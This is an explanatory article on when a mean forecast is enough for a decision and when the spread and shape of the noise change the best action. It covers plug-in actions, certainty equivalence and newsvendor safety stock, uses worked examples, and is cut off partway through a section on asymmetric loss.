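# When a mean forecast is not enough: noise distributions and the choice of action

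## What does a decision-maker need from a forecast?

People usually make forecasts because they have something to decide. Retailers, grid operators, hospitals and weather services all use models to forecast, and most of these forecasts are mean forecasts, which give the average outcome to expect based on what the forecaster knows. For some decisions the average is enough, but for others the best action also depends on how widely, and in what pattern, outcomes scatter around it. Researchers in decision theory, econometrics, operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) and machine learning have all worked on telling these cases apart.

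A shop might have to order its bread the evening before each day's sales. A model that reports only the average forecasts 100 customers for both Tuesday and Saturday. Tuesday counts nearly always fall between 95 and 105, but Saturday counts have ranged from 40 to 160, so few owners would place the same order for both days. How much the orders should differ depends on how much the shop loses on an unsold loaf compared with a customer who leaves without bread.

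### The problem in symbols

Write $x$ for everything the decision-maker knows at the moment of choosing: the day of the week, the weather, last month's sales. Write $Y$ for the outcome, here the number of customers, and $y$ for one particular value of it. The decision-maker picks an action $a$ and then pays a cost $c(a, y)$, which depends on the action and on what happened. The conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each outcome in situation $x$. The optimal action has the lowest expected cost under that distribution:

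$$a^*(x)=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}[\,c(a,Y)\mid x\,].$$

Someone who has only the mean forecast $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]$ often acts as if it were certain to come true. That gives the plug-in action:

$$a_{\text{plug}}(x)=\arg\min_a\ c(a,\,m(x)).$$

The optimal action minimises the average cost over the possible outcomes, while the plug-in action minimises the cost at the average outcome. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information*, a 2025 paper, covers the same set-up under its usual name in the optimisation literature, contextual stochastic optimisation.

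Suppose the shop's owner must also decide whether to call in an assistant, who costs 60. Alone, the owner can serve 110 customers. Beyond that a queue forms and costs the shop 200 in lost business. On Tuesday the owner needs no help. For Saturday, take five equally likely counts:

| Customers on Saturday | 40 | 70 | 100 | 130 | 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, owner alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 80 |
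| Cost, with assistant | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Lowest cost in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 24 |

The forecast for both Tuesday and Saturday is an average count of 100. There is no queue at that count, so the plug-in action on both days is to work alone. This is the right choice on Tuesday, but on Saturday working alone has an expected cost of 80, while calling the assistant costs 60.

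Regret is the extra cost of the chosen action over the best one, but writers use "best" in two ways. It can mean the action with the lowest expected cost, in which case working alone on Saturday has a regret of 80 − 60 = 20. It can also mean the action the owner would have chosen knowing the count. Working alone then has a regret of 0 on the three quiet Saturdays and 140 on the two busy ones, or 56 on average. Even the action with the lowest expected cost has an average regret of 36 by this measure, because the owner pays for an assistant on quiet days too. The two measures differ by the same amount for every action, so they rank actions the same way. Percentages computed from them are not comparable, though, so readers of experiments need to check which measure was used.

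Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, compute expected regret for two stores that share 85 units of stock. Expected demand is 40 units at the first store and 60 at the second, but demand at the first varies twice as widely, and a missed sale there costs nine times as much as a leftover unit. The cheapest split gives the first store about 51 units. Subtracting 7.5 units from each mean, so that the two add up to 85, gives it 32.5 units and costs 35.2% more. The worst of their six splits costs 61.3% more than the cheapest. It gives each store its expected demand if total demand were exactly 85, so part of its regret comes from treating the stock limit as information about demand. An even split, which uses no forecast, happens to come within 6.3% of the cheapest.

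### Why the usual forecast is an average

Most forecasting models learn by making the squared difference between forecast and outcome as small as possible on past data. Take any forecast $f$ in situation $x$, and add and subtract the mean $m$ inside the square:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2\mid x] &= \mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^2\mid x]+2(m-f)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-m\mid x]+(m-f)^2\\
&= \operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)+(m-f)^2\\
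&\ge \operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x),\ \text{with equality only when } f=m.
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle term vanishes because outcomes deviate from their mean by zero on average. The variance adds the same amount to the score of every candidate $f$, so it doesn't affect which one scores best. Any two distributions with the same mean therefore lead to the same forecast, whether they are narrow, wide, lopsided or two-humped.

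Mean forecasts therefore vary less than the things they forecast. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, prove that when the past does not fully determine the outcome, no rule that gives a single number can both minimise squared error and reproduce the overall distribution of real outcomes. On nine real-world benchmarks, they found that accepting up to 5% more squared error often improved the match to that distribution, by a median of 17.3%. This makes the forecasts more realistic across many cases, but each forecast is still a single number, so an owner could not tell from it which days are unpredictable.

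### From forecast to action

Analysts commonly work in two stages, an approach operations researchers call predict-then-optimise. They fit a prediction model by a statistical measure such as squared error, then feed its output into an optimisation problem whose solution is the action. According to *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026), some implementations pass an estimated conditional mean to the second stage, and others pass an approximation of the conditional distribution. Only those that pass the mean produce the plug-in action defined above.

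A more accurate prediction does not always lead to a better decision. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, considers a driver choosing between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route with a random cost that depends on a feature $x$, such as the weather. With a least-squares fit to the cost data, the driver switches routes at about $x = 4$, but the right place to switch is near $x = 1$. A fit with much larger errors overall gives the right switching point. *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) reports a similar result in portfolio experiments on simulated and real data, where the model with the best decisions sometimes had double the prediction error of the most accurate model. This problem is separate from a mean forecast's lack of information about spread, because it concerns which errors in the mean lead to worse decisions. One response is decision-focused learning, which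 trains the predictor on the cost of the resulting decisions.

With a distribution in hand, the decision-maker can proceed as in the Saturday table: list possible outcomes, price every action against each of them, and take the action with the lowest average. This is scenario averaging, also called sample average approximation. In its plain form the list consists of $N$ past outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_N$:

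$$\mathbb{E}[c(a,Y)]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c(a,y_i).$$

As *Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) points out, this treats all past outcomes equally and ignores $x$. The shop would pool its Tuesdays with its Saturdays. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) describes a version that uses $x$ by fitting a model of $p(y\mid x)$ to past data, drawing a batch of outcomes from it for each new situation, and averaging costs over the draws. Two errors remain. Drawing more outcomes reduces the sampling error but cannot remove the model error, which comes from drawing from the wrong distribution.

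### Kinds of uncertainty, kinds of noise

An owner with ten years of records knows the odds for a Saturday well but still cannot predict the exact count. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise that more data cannot reduce. An owner in the first month of business also faces epistemic uncertainty. This comes from limited data or a limited model, and more data can reduce it.

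The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance to most people but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. Aleatoric uncertainty can shrink when the forecaster measures more features, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. If the shop's busy Saturdays are the ones with home football matches, adding the fixture list to $x$ splits one wide distribution into two narrower ones. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data or more features.

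*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case of ignorance that no amount of the usual data removes but a single observation of another kind does. Similarly, an owner could never learn from sales records whether the street will close for roadworks, but could find out with one call to the council. It is safest to read "aleatoric" as short for "irreducible given this $x$ and data of this kind".

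Noise can also have different shapes. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) calls noise homoscedastic when its distribution does not depend on $x$, and heteroscedastic when it does. Most people use these words to describe whether the size of the noise depends on $x$. A kitchen scale that is off by a gram or two regardless of what is being weighed has homoscedastic noise. The time it takes to drive to the airport has heteroscedastic noise if it is 30 minutes, give or take two, at 4 a.m. and 50 minutes, give or take 20, at rush hour. The size of the noise can also depend on the action. For example, investing twice as much in the same share doubles the spread of the gain.

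Multimodal noise has several separate peaks. If a traveller gets home at six after making a connection and at seven after missing it, the mean arrival time may be half past six, when almost nobody arrives. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which a model had to recover a number from a noisy reading of its square. The number and its negative were equally likely. A network trained on squared error settled on 0 for every reading and had the lowest root-mean-square error, 2.88. A model that learned the whole distribution scored 4.09, and averaging its draws into one number improved its score to 2.88, even though this discarded the two peaks.

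Mixed-type noise puts some probability on a single value and spreads the rest over a range. Hourly rainfall is an everyday example, since most hours are exactly dry and the wet ones bring varying amounts. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) describes hourly rain by the chance of any rain and two parameters for how much falls when it does. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (2026) also puts some probability on exactly zero, but uses separate distributions for light and heavy rain.

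Below, "mixed-type" always means a lump of probability at a single value plus a continuous spread. In imaging, the similar phrase "mixed noise" means noise from several physical sources at once. *Mixed-Noise Plug-and-Play with Infimal Convolution Fidelities and Multiple Priors* (2026) cites fluorescence microscopy, where randomness in counting photons combines with electronic noise from the sensor. The sum of those two has no lump, because the sensor noise smears every count into a continuous spread.

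### What a forecaster can hand over

A predictor that represents its own uncertainty can do so in several forms, and they are not equally useful. For the staffing decision, calling the assistant pays when the chance of a queue exceeds 60/200, or 30%. Each form leaves the owner in a different position:

| Output | For Saturday | What the owner learns about the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with a variance | 100, variance 1,800 | A 41% chance if the distribution is bell-shaped; other shapes give other answers |
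| Quantiles (values the outcome stays at or below with a given probability) | 70, 100 and 130 at 25%, 50% and 75% | A chance somewhere between 25% and 50% |
| List of scenarios | 40, 70, 100, 130, 160 | A 40% chance, if the list is representative |
| Set | Between 40 and 160 | A queue is possible |
| Full distribution | A probability for every count | The exact chance |

The caveat on the first row is serious. A shop with 86 customers on nine Saturdays in ten and 227 on the tenth has nearly the same mean and variance, but it has a queue on only one Saturday in ten, so its owner should work alone.

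*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed large pretrained models for time series and found that two-thirds produce only a single number for each future step or a distribution from a fixed family. Scenarios sampled over the whole period can be converted into the other forms by counting, but converting the other forms into scenarios requires extra assumptions. For example, seven separate daily distributions do not determine the distribution of the week's total, because busy days may cluster or be offset by quiet ones. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) describes second-order predictors, which represent epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about the odds themselves, by outputting a distribution over possible distributions.

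### What is always enough

If a decision-maker who minimises expected cost knows the conditional distribution of the outcome, no other information about the situation can improve the choice. Simeone (2026) gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, which is restated below in terms of costs.

Let a rule $a(x)$ assign an action to every situation. Its expected cost is an average over situations of the expected cost within each one:

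$$\mathbb{E}[c(a(X),Y)]=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\,\mathbb{E}[c(a(X),Y)\mid X]\,\big].$$

The action chosen in one situation has no effect on the cost in any other, so the decision-maker can minimise the inner average separately for each $x$. That inner average is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,c(a,y),$$

and $x$ enters it only through $p(y\mid x)$. Choosing at random between actions does not help, because the result is a weighted average of their expected costs and cannot fall below the cheapest. So the best rule picks the action with the lowest sum, and a decision-maker who kept $p(y\mid x)$ and forgot $x$ would lose nothing.

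The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the true distribution, which nobody does in practice, and that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. Simeone also assumes that the action does not influence the outcome. If it does, as when a shop cuts its prices to attract customers, the decision-maker needs one distribution for each action, $p(y\mid x,a)$, and the proof follows the same steps.

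A forecaster who must serve every possible cost function has to provide the whole distribution. Any two different distributions give different chances of exceeding some threshold. In an assistant problem with that threshold, each distribution implies an expected queue cost, which is the chance of exceeding the threshold times the cost of a queue. If the assistant's price falls between these two expected costs, the distributions call for different actions. But a decision-maker has one cost function, or a few. The shop owner needed only the chance of more than 110 customers, and on Tuesday could have managed with the mean. For which costs, and which kinds of noise, is something less than the whole distribution enough?

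## When is the mean all that the decision needs?

For some costs and some kinds of noise, the plug-in action on the mean is also the optimal action, and a fuller forecast cannot improve on it. The test is to price both actions under the distribution of outcomes and subtract:

$$\text{VSS}(x)=\mathbb{E}[c(a_{\text{plug}},Y)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[c(a^*,Y)\mid x].$$

The value of the stochastic solution is the expected regret of the plug-in action, or how much its expected cost exceeds that of $a^*$. Birge (1982) introduced it in *The value of the stochastic solution* as the benefit of solving a planning problem with its random quantities left random instead of replacing them with their expected values. *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Veviurko et al., 2025) added the dependence on $x$. The value can't be negative, because no action has a lower expected cost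 than $a^*$, and it is zero exactly when the plug-in action is optimal. On the shop's Saturday it is 80 − 60 = 20.

A different quantity, the expected value of perfect information, measures what the decision-maker would gain on average by knowing the outcome in advance. The lecture notes *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* compute both for a farmer who must divide land between crops before knowing whether yields will be average, 20% lower or 20% higher. The farmer would earn \$107,240 on average by planning for the average yield, \$108,390 by planning for all three possibilities, and about \$115,406 by knowing the yield in advance. Using the distribution is therefore worth \$1,150 to the farmer, and knowing the yield would be worth about \$7,016 more.

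Computing the value of the stochastic solution exactly requires the optimal action, which planners often use the mean to avoid working out. An upper limit is easier to compute. It follows from an ordering in Madansky's *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming* (1959): the average cost with hindsight is at most the optimal expected cost, which is at most the expected cost of the plug-in action. The value of the stochastic solution is therefore at most the gap between the first and last of these costs. For the shop, that gap is 80 − 24 = 56, and the true value is 20. An owner who found a gap of 2 could use the plug-in action without working out the optimal one.

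### Costs that are linear in the outcome

Suppose that for every action the cost is a straight-line function of the outcome, $c(a,y)=\alpha(a)+\beta(a)\,y$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may depend on the action in any way. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[c(a,Y)\mid x]=\alpha(a)+\beta(a)\,m(x)=c(a,m(x)).$$

Each action's expected cost equals its cost at the mean, so the same action minimises both and the value of the stochastic solution is zero. The noise only needs to have a mean for this to hold, so it can be lopsided, have several peaks or a lump at one value, and change in size with $x$.

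A commuter wants the lowest expected travel time. The route over the bridge takes 20 minutes on nine days in ten and 110 minutes on the tenth, which averages 29. The ring road always takes 32. Comparing these means is enough to choose the bridge, even though no bridge trip takes 29 minutes. On the bad days the commuter's hindsight regret is 78 minutes, but that regret is unavoidable for anyone who can't tell in advance which days are bad. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) prove more generally, in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, that with linear costs, average hindsight regret splits into a part that no rule based on $x$ can remove and a part that depends on the noise only through the conditional mean.

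The same argument covers routes made of many roads. The expected time for a route is the sum of the expected times for its roads, even if the roads tend to jam at the same time, so a route planner needs only one mean per road. Liu lists matching, ranking and network-flow problems with the same structure.

The condition is on the cost, though, so the same roads can fail it when the cost is different. If the commuter has a train to catch in 40 minutes, the cost jumps at 40, and the ring road may be the better choice despite its three extra minutes. A limit on what the decision-maker can do also makes the cost nonlinear. Liu points out that the problem of how much stock to order can be written in two equivalent ways, with a kinked cost or with the uncertain demand in a constraint. Every formula in the second version is linear, but the mean can still give the wrong order.

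### When two forecasts are multiplied

A buyer offers a grower 19,500 for the whole of next season's harvest. The grower expects one of two equally likely seasons:

| Season | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | 120 | 150 | 18,000 |
| Poor harvest | 80 | 250 | 20,000 |
| Average | 100 | 200 | 19,000 |

A grower with separate mean forecasts of tonnage and price multiplies 100 by 200, gets 20,000, and turns the offer down. The true expected revenue is 19,000, so refusing loses 500 on average. The missing term is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

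$$\mathbb{E}[PQ]=\mathbb{E}[P]\,\mathbb{E}[Q]+\operatorname{Cov}(P,Q).$$

Here it is −1,000, because prices fall when harvests are good. The grower's income is not linear in price and tonnage together, but it is linear in revenue, so a mean forecast of revenue would have been enough.

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) proves that separate means are enough if the cost adds the uncertain quantities with fixed weights, or if it multiplies two quantities that are independent given $x$. Outside those cases, the loss from using separate means can be arbitrarily large. The paper constructs pairs of quantities in which one of the two is zero in every outcome, though both have positive means. For example, a coin toss might give a demand of 2 and a delay of 0, or a demand of 0 and a delay of 2. The product is always 0, but the product of the means is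 1. A planner using the means therefore avoids an option that always costs 0 and chooses one with a positive cost. The planner repeats this mistake for every such pair, and as the number of pairs grows, the ratio of the planner's cost to the lowest possible cost goes to infinity.

Cameron and colleagues also simulated a less contrived case, in which a delivery company picks one of 20 sites to serve 20 customers, and its cost is travel time multiplied by demand. They correlated demand with travel time for half the sites, as might happen if rain raised both in a city centre but left motorway routes unaffected. The planner received the best possible separate forecasts of mean demand and mean travel time. With no correlation, it did as well as possible. As positive correlation rose, it increasingly underestimated the cost of the affected sites and chose one of them by mistake. A network trained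 on the cost of its decisions matched the best achievable result at every level of correlation.

One remedy is to include the weather in $x$, so that demand and travel time become independent given what the forecaster knows. This works only if the forecaster finds every shared cause. Cameron and colleagues found published work on bus lines, ride-sharing, car supply chains and depot location that multiplies separate forecasts without, as far as they could tell, controlling for weather or season. None of it came with raw data, so they could not measure the effect of the omission.

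### Quadratic costs and certainty equivalence

Suppose the shop's owner pays the square of the gap between loaves ordered and customers served. Expanding the square gives

$$(a-y)^2=a^2-2ay+y^2.$$

The middle term is linear in the outcome, and the last does not affect which action is best because it is the same for every action. As with the squared error of a forecast, the expected cost is $(a-m(x))^2$ plus the variance, so the best order is the mean, which is 100 loaves on both Tuesday and Saturday. Saturday's variance of 1,800 makes its expected cost much higher, but ordering 110 loaves instead of 100 adds exactly 100 to the expected cost on either day.

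Madansky's report contains a theorem that covers this and the linear case together. If the cost has the form $\alpha(a)+\beta(a)\,y+h(y)$, with any function $h$ that does not involve the action, then

$$\mathbb{E}[c(a,Y)\mid x]=c(a,m(x))+\big(\mathbb{E}[h(Y)\mid x]-h(m(x))\big).$$

The bracket is the same for all actions, so the plug-in action is optimal and the value of the stochastic solution is again zero. Schutte and colleagues guarantee the same result under a stricter condition, that each action's expected cost equals its cost at the mean. The quadratic case shows that these two costs can differ, as long as the difference is the same for every action. If the action multiplies the squared outcome, as it does when a larger action brings larger noise, the variance affects the comparison between actions and the result no longer holds.

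Economists call this result certainty equivalence, and developed it for plans that run over several periods. According to the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024), the term comes from Herbert Simon's work of 1956, and Henri Theil had published a similar result in 1954. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) compared a planner who maximises expected utility with one who sets every uncertain element to its mean. Under certain conditions, both take the same action in the first period. Theil later stated in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that the conditions are a quadratic preference function and linear constraints. He credited the theorem to Simon and its generalisation to himself.

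The restriction to the first period matters. Suppose a workshop has two weeks to fill an order for either 40 or 80 crates, each equally likely, and learns the size after the first week. Its costs in each week are the square of the crates it makes. If it makes $a$ crates in the first week and the order is for $D$, the expected cost is

$$a^2+\mathbb{E}[(D-a)^2]=a^2+(60-a)^2+400,$$

which is lowest at $a=30$. A planner who assumed an order of exactly 60 would also make 30. That planner's schedule has 30 crates for the second week too, but the workshop will actually need 10 or 50. Theil's procedure is to solve the problem again a period later, when the second period has become the first.

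Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe how economists use the result. Economists first solve the problem as if the whole future were known, then replace the unknown future values with their forecasts. More volatile shocks make the decision-maker worse off but leave the decision rule unchanged. Hansen and Sargent assume that the shocks are bell-shaped and that the decision-maker knows the model, including how the shocks are distributed. The workshop calculation did not need bell-shaped shocks because it used only the mean and variance of the order.

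### Symmetric noise with one peak

The mean is also enough for many costs that are neither linear nor quadratic, if the noise distribution is continuous and symmetric around a single peak, which is then at the mean. The cost must have the form $L(|a-y|)$, where $L$ never falls as the error grows.

To prove that $a=m$ is optimal, we can treat $L$ as a sum of small penalties, each incurred when the error exceeds some size $t$. It is enough to show that $a=m$ minimizes the chance of each penalty, or equivalently maximizes the chance that $Y$ lands in the window from $a-t$ to $a+t$. Suppose the window starts centred on $m$ and slides to the right. For each point $m+t+s$ that it gains, it loses the point $m-t+s$. The gained point is $t+s$ away from the peak and the lost one only $|t-s|$, so the density at the lost point is at least as high. Sliding the window right therefore never raises the probability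 that it contains $Y$, for any $t$, and the same holds to the left. So the expected loss cannot fall as the action moves away from the mean.

Rukhin (1978), in *Universal Bayes Estimators*, describes how the best estimate is the same for every even loss function (one that treats errors in both directions alike) when the distribution is symmetric and single-peaked. A decision-maker in this position doesn't need to know the exact loss function.

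In an example from Madansky's report, a factory with 100 items in stock ships some of them to an outlet at \$1 each before knowing demand, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 120. The outlet meets any shortfall by buying locally at \$2 each. If the factory ships $a$ and demand is $y$, the cost is $y+|a-y|$. Shipping the mean, 95, is optimal and costs \$107.50 on average, while shipping 85 costs \$109.50. Madansky attributes the match to the theorem about linear costs, but the cost is not linear in demand, since it is flat until demand passes the shipment and then rises by \$2 per item. The mean is optimal because the error cost and the demand distribution are both symmetric. The value of the stochastic solution is therefore zero, though knowing demand in advance would save \$8.50 on average, even with only 100 items to ship.

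If the local price rises to \$4, the costs are no longer symmetric. The plug-in shipment is still 95, because a planner who believes demand will be 95 never buys locally. That shipment now costs \$120 on average, while shipping all 100 items costs \$116. Asymmetric costs like these are common. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (2010), a reprint of a 1969 paper, the econometrician Clive Granger warned that costs in business and economics are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. In the textbook exercise *Pop-up shop*, a retailer earns 8,920 euros in expectation from the best order and 581 euros less from ordering the expected number of sales.

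If the cost is still the plain distance between action and outcome but the noise is lopsided, there is a limit to the damage. For any action $a$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|a_{\text{plug}}-y|\le|a_{\text{plug}}-m|+|m-a|+|a-y|\le 2|a-m|+|a-y|,$$

since the plug-in action is the available one closest to $m$. The distance $|a-m|$ is itself at most $\mathbb{E}|a-Y|$, so the plug-in action costs at most three times the optimum. *Certainty equivalence* gives this proof and shows that the factor of three cannot be lowered. Suppose an ambulance can wait at kilometre 9 or kilometre 11 of a road. Nine calls in ten come from kilometre 9 and the tenth from kilometre 20, for a mean of 10.1. The plug-in choice is kilometre 11, with an average drive of 2.7 kilometres. Waiting at kilometre 9 would average 1.1.

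### When a better forecast changes the choice

In the simulation by Cameron and colleagues, negative correlation made the planner overestimate the cost of the affected sites but still tend to pick the right one. A wrong estimate does no harm unless it changes how the actions rank.

With a finite list of actions, this gives a simple test. Suppose the shop owner replaces the mean forecast with a rough distribution that puts the chance of a queue on Saturday at 30%, when the true chance is 40%. The expected cost of working alone is then 0 according to the mean forecast, 60 according to the rough distribution, and 80 in truth. Whether the differences matter depends on the assistant's price:

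| Assistant's price | Choice from the mean | Choice from the rough distribution | Optimal choice | Expected regret, mean | Expected regret, rough distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Alone | Alone | Alone | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Alone | Alone | Assistant | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | Alone | Assistant | Assistant | 60 | 0 |

At a price of 150, one action is so much better than the other that even the mean forecast ranks them correctly. At 70, only a forecast that puts the chance of a queue above 35% leads to choosing the assistant, but the two actions are nearly equally good, so the wrong choice costs just 10. At 20, one action is again much better. The rough distribution is good enough to identify it, but acting on the mean forecast, which leaves out the queue, is expensive.

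A large change in the distribution can likewise be irrelevant to the decision. In Liu's example of two routes, adding 5 to the random route's cost in conditions where the driver already avoids it would be a big shift by the standard measures of distance between distributions, but it would not change the driver's choices.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues work out how these effects combine when costs are linear and the forecast means are slightly off. An error of size $\varepsilon$ can change the choice only when the best two actions are within roughly $\varepsilon$ of each other. The share of such situations is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and so is the loss in each one, so the average loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving a small error therefore cuts the average loss to about a quarter. In their simulations on three differently shaped problems, the loss grew as the error to a power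 between 1.980 and 2.016, and departed from the $\varepsilon^2$ pattern as errors became large. They also used the result to allocate a fixed number of sampled scenarios. For a battery that buys and sells electricity over a day at Californian prices, giving more samples to the cases where sampling noise could change a decision lowered expected regret by 30.8% compared with spreading the samples evenly.

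Errors in the distribution are more likely to matter when the decision-maker can adjust the action by any amount. An owner choosing between one assistant and none can ignore many of these errors. But when the owner is choosing how much flour to buy, and the costs of buying too much and too little are unequal, even a small change in the spread of demand usually changes the best quantity a little.

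## Why does noise of varying size change the best action?

An owner buying flour loses one amount for each bag short and another for each extra bag. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who buys the day's copies in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. It seems to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals.

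### The newsvendor rule

Let each unit of unmet demand cost $u$ and each unsold unit cost $v$. Ordering $a$ when demand turns out to be $y$ then costs

$$c(a,y)=u\,\max(y-a,0)+v\,\max(a-y,0).$$

Write $F(a)$ for the probability that demand is at most $a$, given $x$. A buyer who already plans to order $a$ units can ask whether to add one more. The extra unit saves $u$ if demand exceeds $a$ and wastes $v$ if it doesn't, so adding it pays as long as $u\,(1-F(a))>v\,F(a)$. The buyer should stop where the two sides balance:

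$$F(a^*)=\frac{u}{u+v}.$$

The optimal order is the $u/(u+v)$ quantile of demand. If a missed sale costs $u = 9$ and a leftover costs $v = 1$, the buyer should order the 90% quantile and expect to run out on one day in ten. The mean does not appear in the formula. With equal costs, the optimal order is the median, which equals the mean when the noise is symmetric.

The same rule applies to Madansky's factory when the local price is \$4. Each item short costs the outlet an extra \$3, and each surplus item wastes \$1 of shipping, so the best shipment is the 75% quantile of demand. With demand spread evenly from 70 to 120, that quantile is 107.5. The factory has only 100 items in stock, so it should ship all of them.

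Now suppose demand is normal (bell-shaped) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the square root of the variance. Every quantile of a normal distribution lies a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, so

$$a^*=\mu+z^*\sigma,\qquad z^*=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u}{u+v}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most $z$. Inventory planners call the buffer $z^*\sigma$ the safety stock. It is proportional to $\sigma$, so a day with twice the noise needs twice the buffer.

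The cost of ignoring the buffer also has a simple form. An order of $\mu+z\sigma$ leaves an expected shortage of $\sigma[\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))]$ and an expected surplus of $\sigma[\varphi(z)+z\Phi(z)]$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. Multiplying these by $u$ and $v$ and adding gives

$$\mathbb{E}[c]=\sigma\big\{(u+v)\,[\varphi(z)+z\,\Phi(z)]-u\,z\big\}.$$

Ordering the mean sets $z=0$ and costs $(u+v)\,\varphi(0)\,\sigma$. At the best $z$, $(u+v)\Phi(z)$ equals $u$, so the terms containing $z$ cancel and the cost is $(u+v)\,\varphi(z^*)\,\sigma$. The second cost is a fraction $e^{-z^{*2}/2}$ of the first. The percentage that the buffer saves therefore depends only on the ratio of the two unit costs:

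| Shortage cost to surplus cost | Quantile to order | Buffer, in standard deviations | Saving over ordering the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 0.25 | 3% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.67 | 20% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 1.28 | 56% |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 2.33 | 93% |

If a surplus costs more than a shortage, the buffer is negative and the buyer orders less than the mean. When the two costs are nearly equal, ordering the mean loses little. In a teaching example from *Newsboy Problem* (Bricker, 2001), mean demand is 100 and the best order is 112.5. Ordering the mean brings in 4,000 on average, and the best order brings in 4,062.50, less than 2% more.

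### Calm days and windy days

A lunch stall at a ferry terminal serves 100 customers on an average day. Demand is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 on calm days and 30 on windy days, when ferries run late and arrive in bunches. Half the days are windy, and the owner knows the evening before whether the next day will be windy. Each missed customer costs 9 in lost profit, and each unsold lunch wastes 1 in ingredients.

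The mean forecast is 100 every day, so an owner who takes the plug-in action always makes 100 lunches. A second owner uses the rule above and adds 1.28 standard deviations, making 106.4 lunches on calm days and 138.4 on windy ones (ignoring the need for whole lunches). A third owner knows that running out is expensive but has only one estimate of the noise's size, so they add the same buffer every day.

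The best fixed buffer must cover demand on 90% of all days, calm and windy together. Any buffer near 25 covers practically every calm day, so it has to cover 80% of the windy ones. That takes 0.84 standard deviations of 30, or about 25.2 lunches. The expected costs are:

| Lunches made | Calm day | Windy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 100 | 19.9 | 119.7 | 69.8 |
| Mean plus fixed buffer, 125.2 | 25.2 | 58.7 | 42.0 |
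| Mean plus fitted buffer, 106.4 or 138.4 | 8.8 | 52.6 | 30.7 |

Ordering the mean has an expected regret of 69.8 − 30.7 = 39.1 a day. The fixed buffer removes 27.8 of that, and only an owner who knows how noisy each day will be can remove the other 11.3.

On calm days the fixed buffer does worse than no buffer. Demand hardly ever exceeds 115, so the owner throws away about 25 lunches a day. With these costs, using the mean alone is better than adding a buffer of 25.2 on any day when the standard deviation is below about 6.3.

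The yearly records would not show the problem. The stall with the fixed buffer runs out on 10% of days, as planned, but only on windy days. The stall with the fitted buffer also runs out on 10% of days, equally often in both kinds of weather. Papers on safety stock have described this pattern since the 1990s. According to *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026), Campbell pointed out in 1995 that a constant safety stock can protect too much in low-risk periods and too little in high-risk ones when the variance of forecast errors changes over time. Prices, promotions, weather and the calendar all cause such changes, and planners can estimate them from past errors in several ways.

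### Corrections that move with the noise

Economists reached the same conclusion by studying forecasts. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969), Granger proposed handling lopsided costs by adding a constant to the forecast, which he called "useful, although suboptimal". But when the noise is normal with constant variance, adding a constant is optimal. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, credit Granger with that result and name two conditions for it: the variance of forecast errors must stay the same, which it often doesn't in economic and financial data, and the cost must depend only on the error, $y-\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the forecast or order.

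Two propositions remove the first limit. Let $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the outcome given what the forecaster knows at time $t$, and let $L$ be any loss function of the error.

- Proposition 1: if the outcome is normal given what the forecaster knows, the best forecast is $\mu_t+\alpha_t$, where the correction $\alpha_t$ depends only on $L$ and $\sigma_t^2$.
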